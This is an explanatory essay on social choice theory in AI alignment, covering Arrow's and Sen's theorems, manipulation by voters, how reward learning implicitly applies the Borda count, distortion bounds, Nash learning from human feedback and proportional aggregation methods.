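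Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Suppose two of the nine B, C, A voters move A above C. Under the Borda count, A now has 22 points, B 24 and C 23, so B overtakes C, though nobody has changed their mind about B and C. People often confuse this axiom with what happens when an option drops out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow, the economist who made the axiom famous, seems to have illustrated it with an example that doesn't fit it, about a candidate who dies after the poll. Withdrawal can also change a Borda result. If the developer drops A from the original rankings, B beats C by 13 to 10.

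All five rules in the following table satisfy anonymity and Pareto efficiency, and none satisfies independence.

| Rule | Winner among the 23 | Majority criterion | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Monotonicity | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | A | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
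| Copeland | Three-way tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column reflects a theorem that the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988. With four or more options and enough voters, a rule that names a single winner cannot both guarantee participation and always elect a Condorcet winner.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem, from 1951, is the most famous result of this kind. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and it lists five conditions:

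- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

No rule meets all five. Grossi's proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do. Everyone together is decisive, by the third condition. Independence and the ban on cycles then imply that for any group, either the group or the people outside it are decisive, but not both. They also imply that if two groups are decisive, so are the people who belong to both. (If they weren't, one could choose rankings that force a cycle much like the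 one among the 23.) Now suppose that no single person is decisive. Then for each person, everybody else together is decisive, and so is the overlap of all those groups. But that overlap contains nobody, which is impossible. Some single person must therefore be decisive, and that person is a dictator.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can be used to train AI systems while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat people equally, work for every profile, avoid cycles and respect unanimous preferences. They violate only independence, so the theorem doesn't show that democratic alignment is impossible. There is no unique rule because several remain once independence is dropped.

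Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson, which is to weaken independence so that preferences about other options can play some part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have said surprisingly little to justify the condition. One objection it reports concerns the 2000 US presidential election. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, were arguably relevant. Where a voter ranks Nader is some evidence of how strongly that voter prefers one of the other two candidates.

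Giving up independence is a bigger problem for chatbots than for elections. An election usually has a short list of candidates settled by law, whereas the developer of a chatbot samples the responses that people compare. Without independence, that sampling can affect which of two responses ranks higher. Democratic alignment is therefore still possible under Arrow's theorem, but people have good reason to care who chooses the responses.

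Arrow's problem also disappears when there are only two options, because simple majority voting then satisfies all of his conditions. Restricting the possible rankings works too. If everyone's ranking fits a single line of options, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle, and the median person's favourite wins. Here, 19 of the 23 rankings fit the order A, C, B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves a group closer to such a pattern, which would be a reason to let people talk before they vote.

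People can also give grades instead of rankings. If an odd number of people grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent", a rule that ranks the options by their median grades satisfies versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. But the result depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by the same grade. If their standards may differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies. The ratings in OpenAI's CoVal dataset came from people in 19 countries, so differing standards are a concern there.

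Mishra's stronger claim, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", rests on a different theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine share one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it than let the libertine do so. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody do so. If each has the final say over their own reading, the libertine will read the book and the prude won't, though both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Sen proved that no rule can always respect such rights for even two people and also be Pareto efficient.

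Mishra illustrates this with two annotators and three statements about whether a political party is fascist, but the rankings in the example don't produce a conflict. The statement that the party isn't fascist respects both annotators' rights, and one of them ranks it first, so no other statement would be better for both. The conflict in Sen's theorem arises only when people have strong preferences about other people's private spheres. Mishra recommends models aligned with particular groups of users, which would give people more control over what they see. If some users then wished they could trade control of their own chatbots for the ability to interfere with someone else's, the result would be inefficient, but most people could probably accept that.

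### Why honest ballots are hard to guarantee

The two voters who ranked B, C, A changed the Borda winner from C to B, their favourite, by moving A above C. They could have done so without meaning to. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically, one of them could have done it alone. Borda knew about the problem and is said to have answered, "My scheme is intended for only honest men".

Choosing a better rule does not completely remove the incentive to vote strategically. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick exactly one winner without using chance, accept any rankings of three or more options, and allow every option to win under some set of rankings. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Gibbard's later theorem about random dictatorship extends this result to rules that use chance.

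The result guarantees that, for some combination of ballots, somebody could gain by lying. It doesn't imply that this will happen often or that anyone will notice the opportunity. Grossi points out that the definition assumes a manipulator who knows everybody else's ballot, which is unrealistic in a large group. Conitzer and colleagues agree that ignorance makes manipulation less attractive, but warn against relying on it, just as one wouldn't rely on obscurity for computer security. One annotator among thousands can do little, but an organised campaign could tell its supporters how to rank the options.

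When evaluators rate responses numerically, taking the median can sometimes remove the incentive to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the system takes the average, the first evaluator can report 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, closer to 3. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategyproof as long as each evaluator wants only to bring that response's final rating closer to their own honest rating. Someone who wants a rival response to win could still have reason to exaggerate.

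### The rule already inside reward learning

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every way of training on preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. For ordinary reward learning, that rule is the Borda count, at least in the ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response.

With P for people's actual preferences and Q for the Bradley–Terry predictions, as before, fitting minimises the average of

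− P(y beats z) × log Q(y beats z)

over the pairs in the data. When the fit is as good as possible, nudging the score of y up or down makes no difference to this average. For that to be true, the prediction errors for y must cancel out, so that

average over z of Q(y beats z) = average over z of P(y beats z)

where z is a randomly drawn response. The right-hand side is how often people prefer y to a random alternative, which is its Borda score in another form (C's 25 points are the 25 comparisons it wins out of 46). The left-hand side rises with the score of y, because a response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent. The response with the highest Borda score must therefore have the highest reward, and so on down the list. Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof, trace the identity behind it back through several independent rediscoveries to the mathematician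 Ernst Zermelo.

For the 23 people, assuming the data contain each pair equally often, the fitted score of C is about 0.06 higher than that of B and 0.29 higher than that of A. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer C to B 51% of the time, but they actually prefer B by 13 to 10. It can't represent a cycle, because scores on a single scale always form an ordering. If training starts from a model that does each behaviour a third of the time and uses β = 5, the resulting model does C about half the time, B 38% and A 12%. A high enough β would make it do C almost every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes that in the limiting case, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this rule always picks the Borda winner. It objects that a single fixed choice can't express the lack of consensus in a cycle.

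Direct preference optimisation is a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it has the same aggregation problem, because it replaces the reward model without a theory of whose preferences count.

Developers often collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority verdict, treating the rest as noise. This changes the voting rule, probably without their knowing it. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model fitted to these verdicts ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is Copeland's rule. For the 23 people, C's comfortable win over A then counts the same as A's one-vote win over B, and all three behaviours get the same score.

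### What Borda favours

The Borda count rewards being acceptable to many people more than being the favourite of some. Grossi gives a stylised version of a US presidential election in which 49% of voters rank the candidates Gore, Bush, Nader, Buchanan, and 48% rank them Bush, Buchanan, Gore, Nader. Another 2% rank them Nader, Gore, Bush, Buchanan, and 1% rank them Buchanan, Bush, Gore, Nader. Gore beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote, including Bush by 51 to 49. But Bush is the first or second choice of 98% of voters and wins the Borda count by 246 points to 200 for every 100 voters.

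That result depends heavily on Pat Buchanan being on the ballot, though almost nobody wanted him to win. Bush's supporters rank Buchanan between Bush and Gore, which lowers Gore's score. Without Buchanan, Gore wins the Borda count by 149 to 147. In reward learning, a weak response in the comparison data can affect the outcome in the same way.

Critics object that favouring broad acceptability gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The Borda count, for example, scores the second of three options exactly halfway between first and last, which is too high for someone who finds that option barely tolerable. A developer who trained a chatbot to write poems this way might well get inoffensive but bland poems.

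The evidence on political questions points the other way. In the American approval study, people on average rated a balanced response nearly four fifths of the way up from a response that took the other side to one that took their own. The Borda count assumes a halfway rating, so it would have given the balanced response too little credit. The complaint about blandness is therefore much stronger for some kinds of prompt than for others, and a developer who uses one reward model for all of them applies the halfway assumption everywhere.

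### Choosing a rule for a particular decision

Before comparing axioms, a designer needs options that people can rank. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that classical social-choice results are hard to apply directly to AI because the real alternatives are settings of a model's many parameters, not items on a short list. People can instead vote on a few kinds of behaviour, but someone then has to train a model to behave in the chosen way.

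The choice of rule also depends on whether the question has a right answer. Suppose the 23 people are judging which of two answers to a medical question is correct, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and a larger group would do better. Because the aim is accuracy, a designer could reasonably give up anonymity and let doctors' votes count for more. Unequal votes on how a chatbot should discuss basic income would need a different justification, because no one has that kind of expertise on the question.

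When a developer asks the public to spend an evening ranking responses, participation and monotonicity matter a great deal. People will rightly feel cheated if they learn that they would have done better by not voting, or that their support made their preferred option lose. This counts against instant runoff. If a language model wrote the options, some are likely to be near-duplicates, so independence of clones becomes important. That counts against plurality and Borda, and in favour of ranked pairs. But ranked pairs doesn't guarantee participation, so a designer who faces both problems has to decide which failure would be worse.

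For an irreversible decision, such as deleting the archive, it makes sense to violate neutrality deliberately. The company could require 16 of the 23 people to vote for deletion and otherwise keep the archive. A similar requirement for basic income would make the chatbot's current behaviour harder to change, and there is less reason to favour that behaviour because a mistake is easy to correct.

None of these judgments follows from the mathematics. Arrow called the conditions of the theorem "value judgments", and in a case like that of the 23 people they determine who wins. Someone who wants the chatbot to take a side can argue for instant runoff on the grounds that it respects majorities. Someone who wants a verdict can argue that the Borda count finds a compromise, and a supporter of B can say that ranked pairs follows the clearest majorities. All three arguments are respectable, so a developer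 who chooses the rule after seeing the ballots in effect chooses the winner.

The Roman senator Pliny tried something like this. A consul had died, and the Senate had to decide whether to acquit his freedmen, banish them or put them to death. By custom, the Senate would have voted first on guilt and then on punishment, which would have led to banishment. Pliny, who presided and wanted an acquittal, demanded a single vote among the three options because acquittal was the most common first choice. In Grossi's illustrative numbers, 102 senators favoured acquittal, 101 banishment and 100 death. But the senators who favoured death foresaw that acquittal would win, so they voted for banishment, which won.

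Fixing the rule before anyone votes would prevent the crudest version of Pliny's manoeuvre, although a developer who knew public opinion well could still guess which rule would favour the outcome it wanted. Mishra proposes that developers state their voting rule in the documentation they publish with each model, so that outsiders can check it. Mishra also suggests that it would be simplest for all developers to use the same rule, but concedes that it isn't obvious how they would agree on one.

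## Building the rule into training

After announcing its voting rule, a developer still has to build the rule into the chatbot's training. The 23 people can vote on three ways of handling one question, but a chatbot faces millions of questions that nobody has voted on. The developer needs some model of people's preferences to cover those questions, and the rule's mathematical guarantees don't necessarily hold when that model replaces actual votes.

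### Four places for a vote

Conitzer and colleagues describe four designs but do not test any of them. They call the two that keep reinforcement learning "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback" (RLCHF).

In one version of RLCHF, a jury ranks the possible responses to each training prompt, a stated rule merges the rankings, and the reward model then learns from the merged ranking. If the 23 people were the jury and the rule was ranked pairs, the merged ranking would be B, C, A. The training data would always place B above C, without recording that the vote was 13 to 10.

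In the other version, developers first train a model on individuals' ratings to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. They then create, say, 1,000 imaginary people who together resemble the population, predict each person's rating, and combine the ratings into a reward using a formula such as the mean or the median.

The remaining designs don't use reinforcement learning and instead treat the predicted ratings as votes in a simulated election between candidate responses. Developers can train the language model to imitate the winning response, as they would train it on an answer written by a person. Or they can skip this training and hold an election whenever a user asks something. The system might write ten responses, predict how the 1,000 imaginary people would vote and show the user the winner. Some voting rules elect several winners, which the system could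 combine into a list of typical answers.

| Design | When the vote happens | What real people do |
|---|---|---|
| Merged jury rankings | Before the reward model | Rank the responses to each training prompt |
| Combined predicted ratings | After a model of individual raters | Supply examples for that model |
| Imitating simulated winners | Before the final training | Supply examples for that model |
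| Voting on each answer | When a user asks | Supply examples for that model |

Only the jury votes on actual responses, and only on the training prompts. If one juror changed their mind, the developer could rerun the vote with the new ballot. In the other designs, the change would slightly alter the predictions for everybody who shares that person's characteristics. Those predictions may also be inaccurate. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups, so an electorate of voters simulated by such models would be more polarised than the public.

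The reasons for simulation are mostly practical. A human jury of 23 would have to produce 230,000 rankings to cover 10,000 prompts, and users would still ask the chatbot about topics those prompts didn't cover.

### When scores have to generalise

A reward model can't store a separate score for every possible response. In a common design, a language model turns the response into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. This lets the reward model score responses it has never seen, but changing a weight to correct one score also changes others.

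When each response has its own score, standard reward learning follows the Borda count and never ranks a response below one that everyone likes less. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee fails when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit people's choices. For the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of alternatives, they constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the best-fitting reward model ranks them the other way round. This happens even when the developer has everyone's complete ranking, so collecting more answers about the same responses wouldn't help.

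Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a case that needs only one annotator. In this version, the features are detail and warmth, and the annotator weights detail at 0.5 and warmth at 1.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the annotator | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
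| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the squares of the two learned weights must add up to 1. The best fit to the three comparisons then has a weight of almost 1 on detail and about 0.06 on warmth, which puts R above Q even though the only annotator prefers Q. P has far more detail than the other two, so a large weight on detail separates it clearly from both. Q and R differ by only a tenth on each feature, so ordering them correctly hardly reduces the loss. The annotator's own weights, rescaled to meet the limit, get all three comparisons right, but their total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the learned weights.

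Reward learning needn't limit the weights explicitly, because disagreement among annotators can also limit them. If some annotators prefer P to R and others prefer R to P, a very large gap between the two scores fits one group extremely badly, so training keeps the weights small. Ge and colleagues use two groups who disagree about three responses, and then add a near-copy of each response. Both groups prefer the copy of the third response to the original, but the weights that best fit their disagreements score the original higher.

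In these constructions, the response that everyone prefers has almost the same features as its rival. Ranking the two in the wrong order may do little harm, unless people care a lot about a difference that the features barely capture, such as the one-sentence verdict that separates C from B. These are existence proofs, and neither paper measures how often working reward models make this mistake. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as they can be in Constitutional AI. A response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another could then get the higher reward.

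A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem either. The paper extends the result to scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree d. The proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The result also holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters have a suitable limit. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that it holds for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

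They find that weighted-sum rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two voters differ. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover the directions evenly. Even then, the reward model can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

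### Restoring unanimity

Training only on majority verdicts makes the reward model reproduce the majority's ranking whenever such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it, but it doesn't restore unanimity. Sometimes no set of weights fits every majority verdict, so the rule has to override one. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only which side won each comparison will sometimes override a unanimous verdict, because it treats a 23-to-0 win the same as a 12-to-11 win.

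Their own rule is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights.

1. List every pair of responses on which all annotators agree. Keep only the rankings that respect all these agreements and that some set of weights can produce.
2. Among the responses that come first in at least one remaining ranking, choose the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes (its Copeland score), and put it first.
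3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

The first step always leaves at least one ranking, because it never eliminates an annotator's own ranking. The rule satisfies unanimity, the majority criterion and monotonicity, and it reproduces the majority's ranking where possible. However, two groups whose ballots separately produce the same ranking may get a different one when they pool their ballots.

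The calculation is manageable, but the rule requires information that developers rarely have. Fifty sampled annotators may all agree even if the whole population doesn't, and the rule's obligation no longer applies if even one person disagrees. The guarantees also cover only the listed responses, whereas developers train reward models to score new ones. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods.

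### What comparisons leave out

Even an ideal reward model works from incomplete information. As the first section showed, it can't distinguish a divided public from an undecided one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare this can cost. In their model, each person values every response somewhere between 0 and 1, and someone who values y at u(y) prefers it to y′ with probability

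1 / (1 + e^−η(u(y) − u(y′)))

The parameter η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. (The original notation is β, but here β already stands for how hard training pushes towards high scores.) People choose less consistently when their preference is mild, so how often they choose a response is some evidence of how strongly they prefer it. But this frequency levels off as the preference grows stronger. With η = 5, someone who values a response 0.5 more than the alternative chooses it 92% of the time, and doubling the gap raises that only to 99%.

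Suppose η is 5 and there are a hundred responses. About 20% of people value one response, X, at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. X then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always choose it and the majority often choose it by mistake. The other responses also beat each other half the time, so every comparison looks like a coin toss. The average person values X at 0.20 and each other response at 0.08, but we couldn't identify X from any amount of this kind of data.

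Cases like this put a limit on every method that gets one comparison from each person. Distortion, the worst-case welfare ratio that has no upper limit under random dictatorship, cannot be guaranteed to stay below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many responses. For large η, this is about η/2.

| η | How often people choose correctly when the gap is 0.1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
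|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Someone who never makes a mistake chooses the same way whether the gap is 0.01 or 1, so their choices show only the order of their preferences. This is why results get worse as people make fewer mistakes.

Without the penalty for straying from the starting model, fully optimised RLHF always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when η is large, its worst-case distortion is then at least about η, which is twice the best possible distortion. They also prove that it is at most the square of the best possible distortion.

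The penalty can make matters much worse. Suppose η is 5 and there are three responses, K, L and M. For 97% of people, M is worth 1, K is worth 0.2 and L is worth 0. The other 3% value only L, at 1. Nearly every comparison in the data involves M. L wins 3.6% of its comparisons with M because of its few supporters, while K wins only 3.2%, so L gets a higher score than K. If the starting model hardly ever produces M, the penalty keeps M rare, and training shifts the model from K to L. Yet K's average value across the population is 0.19, more than six times L's 0.03. With η = 10, the ratio can be about 500 for a similar population, and the worst case grows exponentially with η.

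Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, tracing this exponential growth to a mismatch between the comparisons, which M dominates in the example, and the model's output, where M almost never appears. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, and prove that if the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's responses, distortion is at most proportional to η, which is the best possible bound up to a constant factor. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the model's own responses instead of reusing an old dataset from another model.

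### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback turns training into a game between two language models and doesn't use scores. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the method works roughly like this.

1. Developers train a preference model on people's comparisons. It reads a prompt and two responses, and predicts what share of people would prefer one to the other. Because it doesn't place responses on a single scale, it can represent a majority cycle.
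2. The language model and an opponent, usually built from the model's own earlier versions, answer the same prompt. The preference model estimates which answer people would prefer.
3. Training makes winning answers more likely. Both players pay a penalty for straying from the starting model.
4. The process continues towards an equilibrium, where no opponent under the same penalty could do better against the model than break even.

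With only three behaviours and no penalty, the equilibrium for the 23 people would be the maximal lottery from the previous section. Always doing C would not be an equilibrium, because an opponent that always did B would win 57% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee in the table above. The argument is short. Call the trained model's average welfare W and that of the best policy W*. At equilibrium, the trained model's answers win at least half the time against any policy, including the best one. The flattening curve also limits how often they can win:

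P(trained model's answer wins) − ½ ≤ η × (W/4 − s × W*)

Here ¼ is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, and s is its average slope from no preference to the largest possible one. The left side can't be negative, so W* / W is at most 1/(4s), which equals the formula above. The guarantee holds for any starting model and any mix of comparisons, as long as the best policy is no further from the starting model than the trained policy is. It assumes that training reaches the equilibrium and that the preference model is accurate.

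The guarantee also covers only the average person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to many overlapping groups at once, such as parents and people who work from home. The method keeps a separate lottery for each group and gives each user a blend of the lotteries for their groups. It still needs only one comparison per person.

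The researchers tested the method on ratings, without training a language model. In one study, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison from each person in the training data and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. In the worst-served of six groups, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single lottery for that group would have given it 28% more welfare. The new method cut this to 1.08. Choosing a coffee at random gave a distortion of 1.12, better than Nash learning, which had raised average welfare at the expense of several groups. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the role of people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The new method cut distortion in the worst-served group from 1.36 to 1.07, while choosing an answer at random gave 1.74.

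These figures come from simulated choices that always followed the ratings, a case in which η is infinite and the theory provides no guarantee. The losses were modest, which suggests that the worst cases are unusual, at least for coffee.

### Two comparisons from the same person

Suppose annotators split evenly between B and C on the basic-income question. Perhaps half of them always want a verdict and half never do, or perhaps nobody cares much. Asking every annotator a second question, about rent control for example, could show which explanation is right. People who chose a verdict once would tend to choose one again if the population is divided, but the two answers would be unrelated if nobody cares much.

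Halpern and colleagues report two proofs that, when preferences depend on weighted features, two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions to recover the full distribution of preferences. Developers could then maximise whatever measure of welfare they chose. For example, suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying people's utilities favours the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. With only one comparison per person, a developer couldn't reliably detect this difference. Asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to choose, can also reveal more.

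RLHF and Nash learning would gain nothing from a second comparison per person, though, because they pool everyone's answers without recording who gave them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit applies to both methods however many comparisons each person makes. To benefit from the extra comparisons, a developer has to record which answers came from the same annotator and use a method that takes this into account.

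### How optimisation enlarges a majority

As the first section showed, hard optimisation can nearly erase a minority view that the reward model recorded accurately. The size of this effect depends on β. If 60% of annotators prefer B to A and the starting model gives each half the time, training with β = 1 produces B in 60% of answers, matching the annotators. With β = 2 the share is 69%, with β = 5 it is 88%, and with β = 10 it is 98%. The result also depends on the starting model. If it already gave B 80% of the time, even β = 1 would raise B's share to 86%.

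Researchers call this preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues summarise studies in which fine-tuning amplified majority views and made responses less diverse. Preference collapse may also explain part of the narrowing that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured. Developers can limit the effect by optimising less aggressively, but they lose some of the improvement on questions where people agree.

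Nash learning mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but not simply because a large minority disagrees. In a 60–40 split between two responses, the majority's choice is the Condorcet winner, and without a penalty the equilibrium gives it every time. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. If a group voted for a single behaviour, it should get that behaviour in every conversation, but a developer who promised each view its share would have to train for that directly.

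### Strategic feedback

Most annotators today are paid to give their judgement and have little reason to lie. This could change if a developer asked the public to vote on how a chatbot treats abortion or immigration. Conitzer and colleagues recommend the median as a defence against exaggerated ratings, and developers could use it in RLCHF to combine predicted ratings.

Training uses the ratings to decide which response wins, and the median doesn't stop an evaluator from misreporting a rating to help the response they prefer. Suppose one evaluator's honest ratings are 7 for a friendly reply and 6 for a formal one. Two others rate the friendly reply 4 and 9, and both rate the formal reply 8. With honest ratings, the median is 7 for the friendly reply and 8 for the formal one, so the formal reply wins. If the first evaluator rates the friendly reply 10 instead, its median rises to 9 and it wins.

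People can also vote more than once. Suppose 90 people rate a response 6 and ten campaigners rate it 0. The median is 6. If each campaigner opens nine more accounts, 100 of the 190 ratings are 0, so the median falls to 0. Conitzer and colleagues point out that votes held over the internet make it important whether a rule is false-name-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by taking part under several names. In practice, a developer would probably have to verify identities as well.

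Simulated votes can be distorted if the people whose judgments train the model answer dishonestly. Conitzer and colleagues include evaluators' characteristics in the prediction model partly so that developers can decide openly how much each part of the population counts. If a campaign adds a disproportionate number of young men to the data, the simulated electorate can still contain the right number of them. But the predictions for young men would reflect the campaign, and whoever chooses the makeup of the simulated electorate could change the result without anyone casting a false vote.

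## Methods that combine proportional representation with aggregation rules

To some extent, a developer can represent views proportionally while following an aggregation rule with stated guarantees. A social choice rule can return a distribution over answers instead of a single winner, and axioms can restrict which distributions it returns. For example, random dictatorship selects each option with probability equal to its share of first choices, and nobody can gain by lying about theirs. But it requires people's first choices, and most preference data consist of comparisons between two responses, pooled without any record of who made them.

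### First choices that comparisons hide

Suppose three people rank three ways of handling the basic-income question. Their rankings are A > B > C, B > A > C and C > A > B, so each option has one first choice. In a second group of three, two people rank them A > B > C and one ranks them C > B > A, so nobody puts B first. In both groups A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses these two groups to prove that no method can carry out a random dictatorship from pairwise results alone, because the method would have to give B a third of the answers in the first group and none in the second, from identical data.

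The comparisons do set a limit, however. Everyone who puts A first prefers A to each of the other options, so the share of people who put A first can't exceed the smallest share A gets in any of its comparisons. For an option y, with z standing for any other option, the upper limit is

u(y) = min over z of P(y beats z)

The method gives each option a probability in proportion to this limit:

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all options)

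Both groups of three have limits of 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the policy is 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. This doesn't match either group's shares of first choices, but every option gets at least three quarters of its share in each group.

| Option | Votes in its two comparisons | Upper limit on first choices | Actual first choices | Probability under the method | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
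| A | 12 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 28% | 35% |
| B | 11 and 13 | 11 | 9 | 38% | 39% |
| C | 15 and 10 | 10 | 6 | 34% | 26% |

The limit for A is exact, but A gets too little because the limit for C is too high. A group here means the people who share a first choice, so nobody had to say which group they belonged to.

### Guarantees of representation and against manipulation

The method satisfies an axiom called population-proportional alignment, which sets a minimum for the ratio of an option's probability to its share of first choices. A ratio of 1 for every option would be perfect. The method guarantees a ratio of at least 1 divided by the sum of the upper limits, which is 23/29, or 0.79, for the 23 people. A developer can calculate this minimum from the comparisons alone. With only two options, the limits add up to 1, so a 60–40 split produces a 60–40 policy.

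The guarantee can be poor when there are many options. Suppose there are 20 options and every pairwise comparison is a tie. The data don't distinguish between the options, so each gets 5%. But half the population may have ranked one of them first while the other half ranked it last, in which case that option gets only a tenth of its 50% share. The paper proves that no method based on pairwise data can always give each option more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of options.

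A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, caps the probability that a group can obtain for its first choice by misreporting the rest of its preferences. Under this method, the cap is never higher than the midpoint between the group's share and 100%. For the six people who put C first, that midpoint is 63%, but a sharper formula in the same proof gives a cap of 37%. The group can reach this cap if the two members who rank the options C, B, A claim to prefer A to B, which raises the probability of C from 34% to 37%. The probability of A, their last choice, also rises, from 28% to 30%, so they may not think it worthwhile.

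Borda has no such cap. In one of the paper's examples, an option loses even though 45% of voters rank it first. When those voters move their second choice to last place, their favourite wins outright. The new method is ex post efficient but not a random dictatorship, so by Gibbard's theorem it still isn't strategyproof.

### Moving towards the majority's choice

A developer who wants to favour majorities can multiply each u(y) by e^(κu(y)) before rescaling, where κ is zero or more. At κ = 0 nothing changes. For the 23 people, κ = 10 gives B 56%, C 33% and A 11%. As κ grows, B's share approaches 100%, because B's worst defeat (12 to 11) is the narrowest. If there is a Condorcet winner, its share approaches 100%, because it has the only upper limit above one half.

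The researchers tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. The win rate is how often people prefer the method's choice to a film picked at random.

| Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio of probability to first-choice share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method, κ = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Proportional method, highest κ | 78% | 0 |

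Proportionality therefore lowered the win rate by 18 percentage points. It also made manipulation much less rewarding. A group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under the new method with κ = 1.

Results with a language model were weaker. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 10,000 comparisons of ten colours by 1,000 simulated people. At κ = 0, the lowest ratio was 0.09 and the model's win rate over the original model was 62%, compared with zero and 86% for direct preference optimisation. In another test they divided a simulated population 80–20, first by expertise and then by preferred style. The theoretical guarantee for two groups is a ratio of 1, but the trained models reached only 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for direct preference optimisation.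 Raising κ also made less difference than it had with the colours, which the researchers attribute largely to noise from the model that classified the answers. They call the results initial evidence, and for now the guarantees hold much better for the formula than for a chatbot trained to follow it.

### Several reward models in place of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement among annotators by training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response to the other equals the share of annotators who do.

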